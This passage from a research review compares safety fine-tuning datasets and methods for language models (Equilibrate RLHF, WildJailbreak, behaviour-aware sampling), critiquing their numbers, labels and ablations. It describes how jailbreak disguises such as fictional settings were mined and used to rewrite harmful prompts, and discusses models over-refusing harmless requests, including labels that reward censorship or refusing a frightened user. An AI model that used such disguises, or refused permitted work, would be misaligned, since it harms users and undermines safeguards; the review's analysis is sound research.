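Compared with DPO on 20,000 examples, the recipe added 5.3 points and the mask added another 15, about three-quarters of the total gain. The recipe alone did slightly worse than DPO on 60,000 examples, so the whole lead over that run came from the mask.

The recipe almost matched the safety of the 60,000-example run with less than a quarter of the data, and it avoided the loss on general benchmarks. It is less clear that the balance of explicit, implicit and mixed harmful data produced this result, because Tan and colleagues don't state how the 20,000 and 60,000 examples were divided. A cleaner test would use the same algorithm to compare the recipe with 14,000 examples in other proportions.

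The scores in the table come from two sets of results, one calling the real-world test "Bal-Safe" and the other "Natural". These are almost certainly the same test, because Qwen2 scores 54.50% before training under both names, and the paper's discussion of "natural" harmful prompts uses Llama3's Bal-Safe score of 90.20%. The masked method's score on Qwen2 differs slightly, at 90.77% under one name and 90.20% under the other. This may be a copying error, since 90.20% is also the Llama3 score, and the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

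A bigger puzzle appears when the results are broken down by category:

| Test prompts | Before training | DPO, recipe | DPO with mask, recipe | Gain from mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHD | 64.85% | 90.40% | 96.30% | 5.90 |
| EHD | 56.90% | 70.50% | 72.90% | 2.40 |
| MHD | 57.50% | 79.70% | 88.75% | 9.05 |
| Real-world | 54.50% | 75.25% | 90.20% | 14.95 |

The team sorted the real-world prompts into the same three categories. If those prompts behaved like the category tests, the mask's gain on them would be a weighted average of its gains on IHD, EHD and MHD, so it could not exceed 9.05 points. The actual gain was nearly 15 points. Either the real-world prompts differ from the synthetic ones in some way that the three categories don't capture, or the scoring differed.

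The masked method's advantage is also much smaller on public prompts. Tan and colleagues tested both models on prompts from BeaverTails and on 3,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Across the four combinations of model and prompt set, the masked method with 14,000 examples beat DPO with 60,000 only once, by 92.0% to 90.5% for Qwen2 on WildChat, and trailed by one or two points in the others. That is still a good result for so much less data, but the lead of more than 12 points appears only on the private test.

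It is not entirely clear what the mask does. In the DPO version, Tan and colleagues' formula applies the mask to a whole pair of answers instead of single tokens, and leaves out the frozen copy of the model that DPO normally uses. The source of the token rewards is also unclear. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build preference data, notes that labels for whole answers can't support token-level training without further approximations. Tan and colleagues say that human annotators labelled the rewards for the DPO version. If the annotators marked individual tokens, the masked version had information that plain DPO lacked, and the comparison isn't purely between algorithms.

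That extra information probably isn't the main reason for the gain. The team also added the mask to two other training methods that used rewards from a reward model: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and rejection sampling, which trains a model on the best of its own answers. The mask raised their real-world scores by 14.75 and 16.45 points, about as much as it did for DPO.

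### Whether missing knowledge explains the EHD failures

The best evidence for the knowledge hypothesis is that EHD failures persisted under all six training methods. The highest EHD score was 74.0%, compared with 97.2% for IHD. Tan and colleagues then tried to supply the missing knowledge by having the masked DPO model look up documents related to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation) and reflect on the risks before answering. The EHD score rose from 72.9% to 90.1%, and the benchmark average stayed around 80%.

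As the hypothesis predicts, retrieval and reflection helped most on EHD, where they removed about 63% of the unsafe answers, compared with about 25% on MHD and 20% on the real-world test. EHD's greater room for improvement in absolute terms doesn't explain this larger proportional reduction.

Even so, the experiment can't show that knowledge was responsible, because it also instructed the model to be cautious. After retrieving information, the model had to look for sensitive or harmful elements in the prompt, consider possible misuse and judge the level of risk. These instructions may work without any new facts. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) describes a method that makes a model pause and check its answer while writing it, with no retrieval or further training. The method reduced the rate of unsafe answers for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and more checks generally reduced it further.

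Retrieval on its own often makes models less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval and found that even a safe model with safe documents could produce unsafe answers. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that simply searching for the user's request raised the rate of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Retrieved documents can give a model the material it needs to carry out a harmful request. Retrieval may still help with EHD, since looking up "acetomorphine" can reveal that it means heroin. But these results make it more likely that much of the safety gain came from the instructions to reflect.

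More caution would also raise the EHD score, whether or not the model understood the prompts any better, and the benchmark average wouldn't show the resulting over-refusal. The team would have needed to run retrieval and reflection separately, and test both on harmless lookalikes such as the paracetamol question, to tell whether better knowledge or more caution raised the score.

An earlier study with the same lead author, *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), gives the hypothesis some independent support. It tested models on 2,000 factual questions about subjects such as Chinese law, health, discrimination and cybersecurity. Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.8% and Llama-3.1-8B only 16.9%, so models of about the size used in *Equilibrate RLHF* lacked a lot of relevant knowledge. Retrieval improved accuracy, particularly for small models, so it can supply missing facts in this area. Self-reflection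 improved accuracy by less than 5%, and models often changed correct answers to wrong ones. If reflection makes a model safer, it probably does so in some way other than supplying missing facts.

*Chinese SafetyQA* also tests more directly whether missing knowledge limits safety. The researchers wrote 336 questions with hidden harmful purposes and estimated that current models had no useful knowledge of the facts behind a quarter of them. They reasoned that no model should therefore score above 75 for safety. Five of the seven models scored below 75, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-Max exceeded it. The lower scores are weak support for the hypothesis, because a model can give unsafe answers for many reasons. The two exceptions show that good safety training can partly make up for missing facts, which the strict version of the hypothesis rules out.

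The scaling results also fit poorly with the hypothesis. If safety training adds little knowledge, the EHD score should level off, but it kept rising with more EHD. Learning more forbidden terms from the extra examples shouldn't directly raise the score, because the team kept the risky terms in the training prompts separate from those in the test prompts. The model may have learned about related terms, or it may have become more cautious about any unusual name, which is the "over safe" state the study set out to avoid.

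IHD may also have levelled off first simply because its prompts were easy, whatever caused the remaining failures. *DataRx* compares safety examples that a model already handles with ones that expose its weaknesses, and finds that the familiar ones mostly reinforce existing behaviour. Qwen2 started with a higher score on IHD than on EHD and passed 90% after DPO on the recipe. By then, most new IHD examples would have covered what it could already do.

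Those remaining failures may also involve poor understanding. *SafeRBench* (2025) scores models on how well their written reasoning identifies what the user is trying to do. Models that did this better also gave much less risky answers, with a rank correlation of about −0.95. A correlation across models doesn't prove that recognising intent causes safer answers, but it casts doubt on whether IHD failures are purely alignment failures. To respond properly, a model has to recognise that a request is malicious, just as it has to know what acetomorphine is.

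The hypothesis is plausible for prompts like the phenazepam one, but there is only weak evidence that it explains most EHD failures. A fairly easy test would be to ask a model what each risky term means, then compare how often it responds unsafely to prompts with terms it knows and prompts with terms it doesn't. If the hypothesis is right, larger models should also need less EHD, because they know more. Scores on *Chinese SafetyQA* rose from 22.2% for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights to 58.7% for the one with 72 billion.

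### What the labels count as safe

EHD also includes terms that are risky only because a government prohibits them. The labelling guide tells the language model that sorts the prompts to act as a safety officer for a model developed by the government. The guide's example of EHD is a question about the exact date of a political incident that the Chinese authorities censor. The guide classifies the question as risky, although it notes that the question contains no sarcasm, insult or other bad intent.

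Tan and colleagues mask the name of the event, but their description fits the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. When a user asks the model's opinion of it, the "safe" answer is "Sorry, I cannot help you with that." One of the "unsafe" answers is that the event was a movement the authorities eventually suppressed.

One IHD example is the question "What happened in Peking in 1980s?" Nothing in it suggests malice, so it doesn't meet the study's definition. The "safe" answer describes economic reforms, new roads and a revival of traditional culture, but leaves out the protests. The "unsafe" answer covers much the same topics and also mentions the protests. Training on this example rewards a model for leaving out a major event when a user asks an ordinary history question.

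Some labels are questionable for reasons other than political censorship. In another EHD example, a user describes meeting a man who was taking drugs, refers to him with a racial slur, and asks how to stay safe because they are afraid of being hurt. The "safe" answer is again a flat refusal. One "unsafe" answer gives sensible advice, such as changing route and telling a friend where you are, but repeats the slur. Another "unsafe" answer calls the word unfamiliar and offers to help the user stay safe. A better answer would avoid the slur, perhaps object to it, and still help the user.

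Safety data with many answers like this would teach a model to refuse people who need help. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* had this problem, although its developers did not use such labels. After they restored the share of general data, the model still refused some users who wanted to help a friend in crisis. They fixed this by adding more helpful examples and repeating the ones about crises. The refusals in *Equilibrate RLHF* also fit poorly with the paper's claim that its masked models tend to correct users and offer guidance instead of simply refusing.

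Ideology and politics make up about 19% of the EHD pool, which may be part of the reason EHD needed more data than IHD. A model can work out from general knowledge that a poison is dangerous, but it has to learn specifically which events a government has banned from discussion. A developer with a shorter list of forbidden terms might need much less data. *Chinese SafetyQA* can't settle this, because it leaves out political and ideological questions.

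The use of GPT-4 as the judge adds further uncertainty. Because of commercial confidentiality, the team published only a simplified version of the judge's instructions. In one example given to the judge, a user asks about a favourite film, and the answer is rated unsafe even though it only recommends *The Shawshank Redemption* with a warning about mature themes. The instructions also allow a "conditional" rating for answers with minor problems, but the team doesn't explain whether these count towards the safety score.

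Some of the reported numbers also disagree. Scores on IHD prompts are 94.3% for masked DPO and 83.4% for plain DPO in the appendix text, but 96.3% and 90.4% in the table beside it. The mask's gain is therefore 10.9 points in the text and 5.9 in the table. The same table repeats one benchmark's row of scores under another benchmark's name. These errors don't overturn the main pattern, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

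No one seems to have independently replicated the EHD, IHD and MHD results. Shen and colleagues and Song cite the study as work on the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but they don't repeat its experiments. Other researchers can't rerun the main comparison because the team withheld the real-world test, saying it contains prohibited material, including disputed political events and negative information about leaders. They could repeat the scaling experiment on public prompts with a different set of rules, and add the missing measure of over-refusal.

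## WildJailbreak: direct and adversarial prompts, harmful and harmless

*Equilibrate RLHF* put some of its risky terms inside attacks, so it is hard to tell whether a model failed because of what a prompt requested or how it was phrased. WildJailbreak, a public dataset of about 262,000 examples, separates the request from the phrasing. Every prompt is either direct or adversarial, and either harmful or harmless. Jiang, Rao and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, released the dataset with *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) and trained models on different combinations of the four kinds of prompt.

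### Four kinds of prompt

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | 50,050 prompts by GPT-4 on 13 harm topics. GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals, with instructions to be as helpful as possible. | 50,050 prompts by GPT-4 that use alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects. GPT-3.5 wrote helpful answers. |
| **Adversarial** | 82,728 disguised versions of the direct harmful prompts, by GPT-4 and Mixtral. Each has the refusal written for its direct version. | 78,706 versions of the direct harmless prompts, rewritten in the same way. GPT-3.5 answered the rewritten prompts. |

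Jiang and colleagues took the disguises from real users, by searching two large collections of chatbot conversations for harmful prompts that had got past a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 then listed the disguises in each of about 16,850 prompts, and the team grouped these into about 5,700 kinds. The most common was a fictional setting. The prompts averaged about six disguises each, compared with about two in samples from older safety datasets, including the one by Bianchi and colleagues. A language model then made new adversarial prompts by rewriting direct ones, using two to seven of the common disguises each time.

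Each disguised harmful prompt is paired with the refusal to its direct version, so the model learns to respond to the request inside the disguise. If a shoplifting question is hidden in a story, the target answer is still a refusal to help with shoplifting, with no mention of the story.

Some prompts are probably in the wrong cell. An automatic classifier removed harmful-looking items from the harmless prompts and harmless-looking ones from the harmful prompts, but it matched human labels on only 90% of direct prompts and 81% of adversarial ones. The harmful cells also include some fairly mild requests. In one, a user describes symptoms and asks whether they have a psychotic disorder. Another developer might want the model to discuss that question with care.

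### What each part contributed

For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model from Meta with no earlier safety training. They removed the refusals from Tulu2Mix, a public collection of instructions, which left about 300,000 general examples. They then added 200,000 safety examples, 50,000 of each kind. They also trained other versions on only some of the kinds.

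HarmBench is a test of direct harmful requests. The team made its own adversarial test of 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. It also combined HarmBench requests with older jailbreak templates that people had shared online. The results, in percent, were:

| Safety data | HarmBench, unsafe | Adversarial, unsafe | Older jailbreaks, unsafe | XSTest, over-refusal | Adversarial, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
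| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Direct only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| Direct harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 7.2 | 54.8 |

Training on direct prompts alone almost eliminated harmful answers to direct requests, but 57.5% of the adversarial attacks still worked. More surprisingly, the model trained only on adversarial prompts gave harmful answers to 20.8% of HarmBench, where the requests are stated plainly. The general data probably taught the model to comply with short, plain requests, and the safety data contained no examples of refusing them. Klerings and colleagues found something similar with grammar, where a model that had learned to refuse requests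 phrased as commands often failed to refuse requests in other grammatical forms.

The 57.5% figure probably overstates how much adversarial training helps against attacks in general. The harmful requests in the team's adversarial test differ from those in the training data, but their disguises come from the same pool and the same rewriting method. On the older jailbreaks, the gap between direct-only and adversarial-only training was 28 points instead of 55. On a third set of attacks, built from simple templates, the direct-only and adversarial-only models refused almost equally often (79.8% and 80.0%), and the model trained on all four kinds of data refused 86.8%.

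The HarmBench figures are also limited because they cover only 159 of the benchmark's 320 prompts. On all 320, the unsafe rate was 9.1% for the full mix and 25.3% for adversarial training alone. Of the full mix's 29 failures, 25 involved copyright or cybercrime.

### Whether size or chance explains the results

The versions compared in the ablation almost certainly differ in size, which is the kind of flaw described in the first section. Jiang and colleagues don't state how many examples each version used. If they removed the excluded kinds of prompt without replacing them, the full mix had 200,000 safety examples, direct-only training had 100,000, and direct-harmful-only training had 50,000.

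A second set of runs largely settles the question for direct and adversarial data. The team halved the general data to 150,000 examples and trained on equal amounts of direct, adversarial or mixed safety data, from 2,000 to 60,000 examples. Each type was half harmful and half harmless.

| Safety examples | Type | HarmBench, unsafe | Adversarial, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 69.2% | 72.5% |
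| 2,000 | Direct | 7.5% | 64.0% |
| 2,000 | Adversarial | 32.1% | 10.8% |
| 2,000 | Mixed | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| 60,000 | Direct | 0.6% | 57.0% |
| 60,000 | Adversarial | 15.7% | 2.8% |
| 60,000 | Mixed | 2.5% | 2.3% |

A model trained on the small mixed set, which contained only about 500 adversarial harmful prompts, did far better on the adversarial test than one trained on 60,000 direct examples. For a developer who is concerned about attacks and has only direct prompts, adding more of them is therefore mostly wasted effort.

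Jiang and colleagues report no repeated runs, error bars or significance tests. On the older jailbreaks, the direct-only model's unsafe rate fell from 50.3% to 41.7% when the safety data grew from 30,000 to 40,000 examples, then rose to 46.0% at 50,000. Some of this variation is probably noise.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of where such noise comes from. Chang, Kuo and colleagues gave 150 small models the same safety training, using data that included WildJailbreak. The models came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs on each. The choice of dataset accounted for about half of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked, the particular pretraining run for about a third, and the order of the fine-tuning examples for the remaining 19%. All the 7B versions in WildJailbreak's ablation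 started from one base model, so differences in pretraining can't have affected the comparison between them. Those differences do make it less certain that another base model would give the same numbers.

This matters for the differences of two or three points, which include most of those on XSTest, but not for the differences of 50 points.

### The value of harmless lookalikes

Without harmless examples, refusals of harmless adversarial prompts rose from 1.6% to 54.4%, or from 4 to 136 of the 250 prompts. Over-refusal appeared whenever every adversarial training prompt was harmful, presumably because the model could then fit the data by refusing any prompt that looked disguised. The total amount of safety data can't explain the increase, because the model trained only on direct harmful prompts had the least safety data and refused 2.0%, while the model trained only on adversarial harmful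 prompts refused 54.8%.

The evidence that direct harmless lookalikes help is much weaker. Removing all the harmless examples raised over-refusal on XSTest from 8.8% to 10.0%, or three more of its 250 safe prompts. A model with no safety data refused 8.4%. By contrast, the model by Bianchi and colleagues refused more than half of its safe test prompts after training on 2,000 safety examples. The share of safety data doesn't explain the difference, because it was higher here. The larger and more varied general data may have included enough harmless uses of alarming words to prevent over-refusal.

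One comparison gives more support for training on direct lookalikes. Over-refusal was 10.4% for the model trained on direct harmful prompts alone and 6.4% for the model also trained on direct harmless lookalikes, a difference of ten prompts. But the second model also had more safety data, and a difference of that size could be partly chance.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* concludes that all four kinds of data are indispensable, but every version in the ablation leaves out at least two of them. The obvious missing run would drop only the direct harmless prompts. It might show that a developer could skip writing them, since Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 write many of these prompts to fit XSTest's own categories and still gained very little on XSTest.

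Adding harmless examples also unexpectedly made the model safer on some tests. Adding them to the harmful examples reduced the unsafe rate on the older jailbreaks from 36.7% to 14.0%. It also reduced toxic text on ToxiGen, a test that prompts models with hateful statements about minority groups, from 1.8% to 0.2%. Adding harmless examples to adversarial harmful ones reduced toxic text on ToxiGen even more, from 15.5% to 0.1%. But adding them to all the harmful examples raised the unsafe rate on the team's own adversarial test from 0.2% to 1.7% and lowered refusals of XSTest's unsafe prompts from 88.5% to 86.5%.

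A bigger dataset doesn't explain this well either. In the runs with less general data, a mixed set of only 10,000 examples reached 24.7% on the older jailbreaks, clearly better than the harmful-only model. More plausibly, a model trained only on harmful attacks can learn to recognise their style and then fail on attacks in another style. Harmless prompts in the same style force the model to judge the request itself, because it can't rely on style. If this is right, developers should include harmless adversarial prompts even if they don't care about over-refusal. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't obviously apply to ToxiGen, which uses no disguises.

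### How much of the dataset a model needs

Jiang and colleagues measured overall behaviour by averaging the share of harmful prompts that received no harmful answer and the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse. They found a large gain from 2,000 examples but reported needing up to 60,000 to raise this average above 95%.

On WildJailbreak's own adversarial test, the gains levelled off early, with the first 2,000 safety examples producing about four-fifths of the improvement. The score rose from 63.6% without safety data to 90.9% with 2,000 mixed examples, 95.2% with 10,000 and 97.3% with 60,000. In the runs with the full 300,000 general examples, going from 20,000 to 200,000 safety examples raised the score from 95.7% to 98.4%. These later gains more than halved the error rate, which could matter to a developer with millions of users.

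Over-refusal fell as the mixed data grew. The model refused 8.8% of the harmless adversarial prompts after training on 2,000 examples and 3.2% after 60,000. In experiments by Meta and by Bianchi and colleagues, adding safety data increased over-refusal, but the data they added didn't include a matching harmless prompt for every harmful one.

The safety data also did not reduce general ability much, though it made up 40% of the full mix. MMLU went from 49.5% to 49.7% and GSM8K from 35.0% to 33.0%, while the score for multi-turn conversation rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10. This suggests that the loss in *Equilibrate RLHF*, where the share of safety data was about 19%, was not caused by a large share alone. The training method probably explains the different results better than the helpful answers in half of the WildJailbreak examples, because the harmful-only version also kept its MMLU score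 (49.3%). Tan and colleagues used DPO on a model that already had instruction and safety training, whereas Jiang and colleagues used SFT on a base model.

### Why older safety data didn't help

The team also trained a model on the safety data that was publicly available before WildJailbreak. This data combined Anthropic's preference dataset HH-RLHF, another preference dataset called Safe-RLHF, and a collection of jailbreak prompts. The model gave harmful answers to 66.0% of the HarmBench prompts, compared with 59.1% for the model trained without safety data.

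That difference is only 11 prompts out of 159, and on all 320 HarmBench prompts the two models were nearly level, at 54.1% and 54.4%. We can more safely conclude that the older data didn't help on direct requests than that it did harm. The unsafe rate on the older jailbreaks fell from 66.0% to 27.3%, but only because the training data included jailbreaks from the same source as the test. With the two preference datasets alone, the rate was 71.0%.

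The combined result also doesn't show that the two preference datasets had opposite effects. Safe-RLHF by itself raised the unsafe rate on the 159 HarmBench prompts to 77.4%, while HH-RLHF lowered it to 45.3%. HH-RLHF also produced the highest over-refusal rate on XSTest of any version, at 14.0%.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from using preference data for SFT. Annotators mark one answer as better than the other, but the better one may still be harmful. Suppose a model gives two answers to a question about how to commit burglary, one with detailed instructions and one with vague instructions, and an annotator prefers the vague one. DPO uses the pair to make the vague answer more likely relative to the detailed one. SFT discards the comparison and trains the model to reproduce the vague answer, so the model still learns to help with burglary.

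This is plausible, and it fits the Safe-RLHF result especially well. The team could easily have checked it by removing harmful preferred answers before SFT or by running DPO on the same pairs, but they did neither. Developers who use preference data for SFT should at least filter it first. Some still use it this way. Chang and colleagues, for example, replaced WildJailbreak and the other safety data in their SFT mix with a combination that included BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF.

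Refusals that happened to be in the general data, Tulu2Mix, were more useful than any of these older datasets. With those refusals included, training on Tulu2Mix alone gave an unsafe rate of 20.8% on HarmBench. Jiang and colleagues removed them because some answers refused at first and then complied. An ablation of safety data can therefore be badly misleading if the general data contains uncounted refusals.

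### Use in later open models

WildJailbreak became a standard part of the training data for the Allen Institute's own models. *Tulu 3* (2024), a fully published recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, uses 50,000 of its examples in SFT. It also uses 50,000 from WildGuardMix, a related dataset from *WildGuard* (2024) that covers direct and adversarial prompts, both harmful and harmless. Another 11,000 come from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should decline for various reasons, for example because they are impossible to answer. The three datasets make up about 12% of the SFT mix. OLMo 2 1B follows the same recipe.

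The ablation in *Tulu 3* is consistent with the earlier finding that safety data reduces general ability only slightly. Removing all three safety datasets lowered the 8B model's average safety score from 93.1 to 74.7. Most other scores changed by less than two points, and some rose slightly. The team also found that contrastive prompts, such as those in CoCoNot, helped to prevent over-refusal. Because the ablation removed the three datasets together, it can't show what WildJailbreak added or whether each of its four kinds of prompt was necessary. Refusals in the general data, which included 100,000 real conversations with GPT-4, may also have contributed to the score of 74.7 without safety data.

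Developers have been more willing to replace the answers than the prompts. GPT-3.5, already an old model in 2024, wrote all of WildJailbreak's answers. The instruction data for *Olmo 3* (2025) builds on the OLMo 2 mix but replaces the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

Improving the answers in safety training data can help more than adding prompts. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to draft an answer and then check whether it is safe. A model trained this way on 63,000 WildJailbreak examples resisted several types of jailbreak better than one trained on the original 262,000. Adding other kinds of attack to the training data improved resistance further, so WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts didn't cover every kind of attack useful for training.

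The best independent support for including harmless adversarial prompts comes from *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026). Fine-tuning two models only on harmful WildJailbreak prompts made them refuse more than 78% of harmless adversarial ones, whether the researchers chose the harmful prompts at random or picked the hardest ones for the model. Adding an equal number of harmless adversarial prompts lowered over-refusal to between 30% and 66%, with only a small increase in successful attacks. The researchers left out direct harmless prompts because they thought over-refusal wasn't a problem there, which fits the small effect on XSTest in the original ablation.

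Both studies found an effect in the same direction, but its size differed greatly. Jiang and colleagues reduced over-refusal to 1.6% using 50,000 harmless adversarial prompts, 50,000 direct ones and 300,000 general examples. Matching each attack with one harmless lookalike isn't always enough, and it is hard to tell which of the other components made the difference.

The four-way division is also still used with other training methods. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) uses 1,500 WildJailbreak prompts of each kind to study distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. It uses only the dataset's prompts, and scores the student on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses WildJailbreak's adversarial test prompts to check a defence that needs no further training. No open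 developer appears to have repeated the full four-way ablation on a newer model, so the evidence for including each kind of prompt still comes mainly from single training runs of Llama 2 7B.

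## Behaviour-aware sampling: refusals and the spread of harm topics

WildJailbreak pairs every harmful prompt with a refusal and every harmless one with a helpful answer. In older safety datasets, some answers respond safely to a harmful prompt without refusing it, and others refuse a harmless prompt. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) asks which of these combinations of prompt and answer a developer should choose when adding only a few dozen or a few hundred safety examples. "Catastrophic forgetting" is the paper's term for the way fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can undo a model's earlier safety training.

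The main experiment fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general examples from Alpaca and between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. The safety examples came from the dataset by Bianchi and colleagues, which has 2,483 pairs in the version used.

### Four types of prompt and answer

The team used WildGuard, an automatic classifier, to sort the pairs into four types:

| Type | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
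| Refusal of a harmful prompt | Outline steps to steal from Starbucks | A refusal, with advice to get things legally |
| Safe compliance with a harmful prompt | Research religions with customs considered intolerable to others | A list of controversial practices and a call for respect |
| Refusal of a safe prompt | Research the laws regarding store robberies in Kentucky | A warning that robbery is illegal, with little about the law |
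| Compliance with a safe prompt | Demonstrate how to cook something | An offer to help and a question about what to cook |

The sorting is rough. The question about religions isn't clearly harmful, and the robbery answer gives the user a little of what they wanted. Kim and Kim compared WildGuard with human judges on one model's answers to harmless prompts and found only moderate agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

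Pham and colleagues compared the types by adding 50 random examples of one type at a time, and repeated this ten times. Refusals of harmful prompts lowered the harm score most, and helpfulness on ordinary instructions stayed level.

This is unsurprising, because the test consisted of harmful prompts and only one of the four types shows a model how to refuse them. The cooking example is general data, and adding 50 such examples to 20,000 should change almost nothing. Measuring over-refusal for each type would have been more useful. Refusals of safe prompts probably increase over-refusal and compliant answers may reduce it, but a helpfulness score on ordinary instructions would show neither effect.

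The team found the same advantage for refusals in BeaverTails. GPT-4o mini rewrote the dataset's unsafe answers as about 3,000 refusals, and these reduced successful attacks more than BeaverTails' own safe pairs at every sample size. But the refusals came from a much newer model than the original answers, and the prompts were ones that Alpaca-7B had answered unsafely. Either difference could explain some of the gain.

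### Choosing examples by topic

The second part of the method spreads the examples across harm topics. A language model first labels each pair with one or more topics from BeaverTails. Stratified sampling then draws the same number of pairs at random from each topic. With 14 topics, a sample of 150 has about 11 pairs per topic. A purely random sample follows the dataset's proportions, so it might include 50 pairs on a common topic and one on a rare topic.

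Prototypical sampling picks the most typical pairs in each topic instead. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. If a topic has $n$ pairs with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, its centroid (average embedding) is

$$\bar{e} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}{n}.$$

The method ranks pairs by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as this centroid (their cosine similarity) and keeps the top few.

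Suppose a fraud topic contains a phishing email, a fake call from a bank and a forged will, with invented embeddings $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their centroid is about $(0.6, 0.53)$. The cosine similarities to the centroid are about 0.75 for the email, 1.00 for the call and 0.66 for the will, so the method picks the fake call first and the forged will last.

Prototypical sampling therefore tends to leave out unusual requests and may pick several near-copies of the same one. The embedding covers the answer as well as the prompt, so a pair can look typical partly because its refusal uses the usual wording. This may be why the method did well on small samples and badly on some larger ones. With 350 examples, its refusals-only version scored 0.90 for harm, compared with 0.75 for random sampling, but that was a single training run, so the difference could be due to chance.

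### How much selection helps

The harm score runs from 0 to 4, and lower is better. Without safety data, the model scored 2.37. These are the averages for random and stratified sampling, with the reported confidence intervals:

| Safety examples | Random | Balanced by topic | Balanced by topic, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 | 2.07 ± 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.59 ± 0.13 |
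| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 | 1.19 ± 0.14 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 |
| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.04 |

Balanced refusals beat random examples by 0.29 points at 150 examples, 0.15 at 250 and 0.04 at 1,000. Their intervals do not overlap at 100 and 150 examples, but do at every other size. The interval for topic balance alone overlaps with the random one at every size, though only just at 150. Averages can differ even when their intervals overlap slightly, so balanced refusals probably also helped at 50 and 250. From 350 upwards there is little evidence that selection matters. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup could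 shift safety scores, which is another reason for caution about small gaps.

The methods probably converge because a sample of 1,000 is 40% of the dataset, so even two random samples of that size share about 400 examples. A large random sample also covers most topics without balancing, and balanced sampling may run out of pairs for the rare ones.

Another measure of the advantage is the number of random examples needed to reach the same score. Interpolating between the rows suggests that 150 balanced refusals scored the same as about 205 random examples, and 250 the same as about 325. Selection therefore saved roughly a quarter of the examples. This saves very little money if a language model writes the answers, since the team spent only about $0.70 on the 3,000 BeaverTails refusals. Careful human review would cost much more.

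Careful selection improves a small set of refusals, but 150 balanced refusals still left the harm score at more than twice its level with 1,000 examples. On SALAD-Bench, a public test that includes attack versions of harmful prompts, the unsafe rate was 20.4% with 150 balanced refusals and 6.3% with 1,000 examples. Pham and colleagues nonetheless conclude that a small, well-chosen set is more effective than a large one. Over-refusal is a better reason to keep the set small, because it rose with the number of refusals under every selection method they tested.

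It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the spread of topics. The table has no column for refusals drawn at random, which would show whether balance still helps once every example is a refusal. At 100 examples, balance alone improved the score by 0.02, and restricting the sample to refusals improved it by another 0.23. At 150, the same two steps improved it by 0.16 and 0.13. Refusals probably matter at least as much as balance, perhaps simply because examples like the cooking one no longer take up places in the sample.

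### The 41% figure

According to the abstract, the method cuts harmfulness by up to 41% with only 0.05% additional training data. The data figure is too low by a factor of ten. The only score in the results that matches a 41% reduction is 1.39, from a model trained with 100 safety examples and 20,000 general ones, which is an addition of 0.5%. An addition of 0.05% would be ten examples, fewer than the team ever tested.

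Pham and colleagues published the study in November 2025 under a new title, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*. The results tables are the same, and the abstract still gives the figure as 0.05%.

The 1.39 is also a favourable result to single out. It comes from a third selection method, which assigns each pair to the BeaverTails topic it most resembles and keeps the closest matches, here only among refusals. The team trained one model per sample size with this method, and the score was slightly worse with 150 examples, at 1.44. Balanced refusals, averaged over several runs, cut harmfulness by 33% with 100 examples and by 50% with 150. Choosing 100 examples at random cut it by 22%, so more than half of the headline reduction would have happened without any selection.

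### Whether the experiment measures forgetting

Pham and colleagues cite the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training to lose, so their main results provide little evidence about forgetting. Their experiment measures how quickly a model learns to refuse, much like Bianchi and colleagues' experiment.

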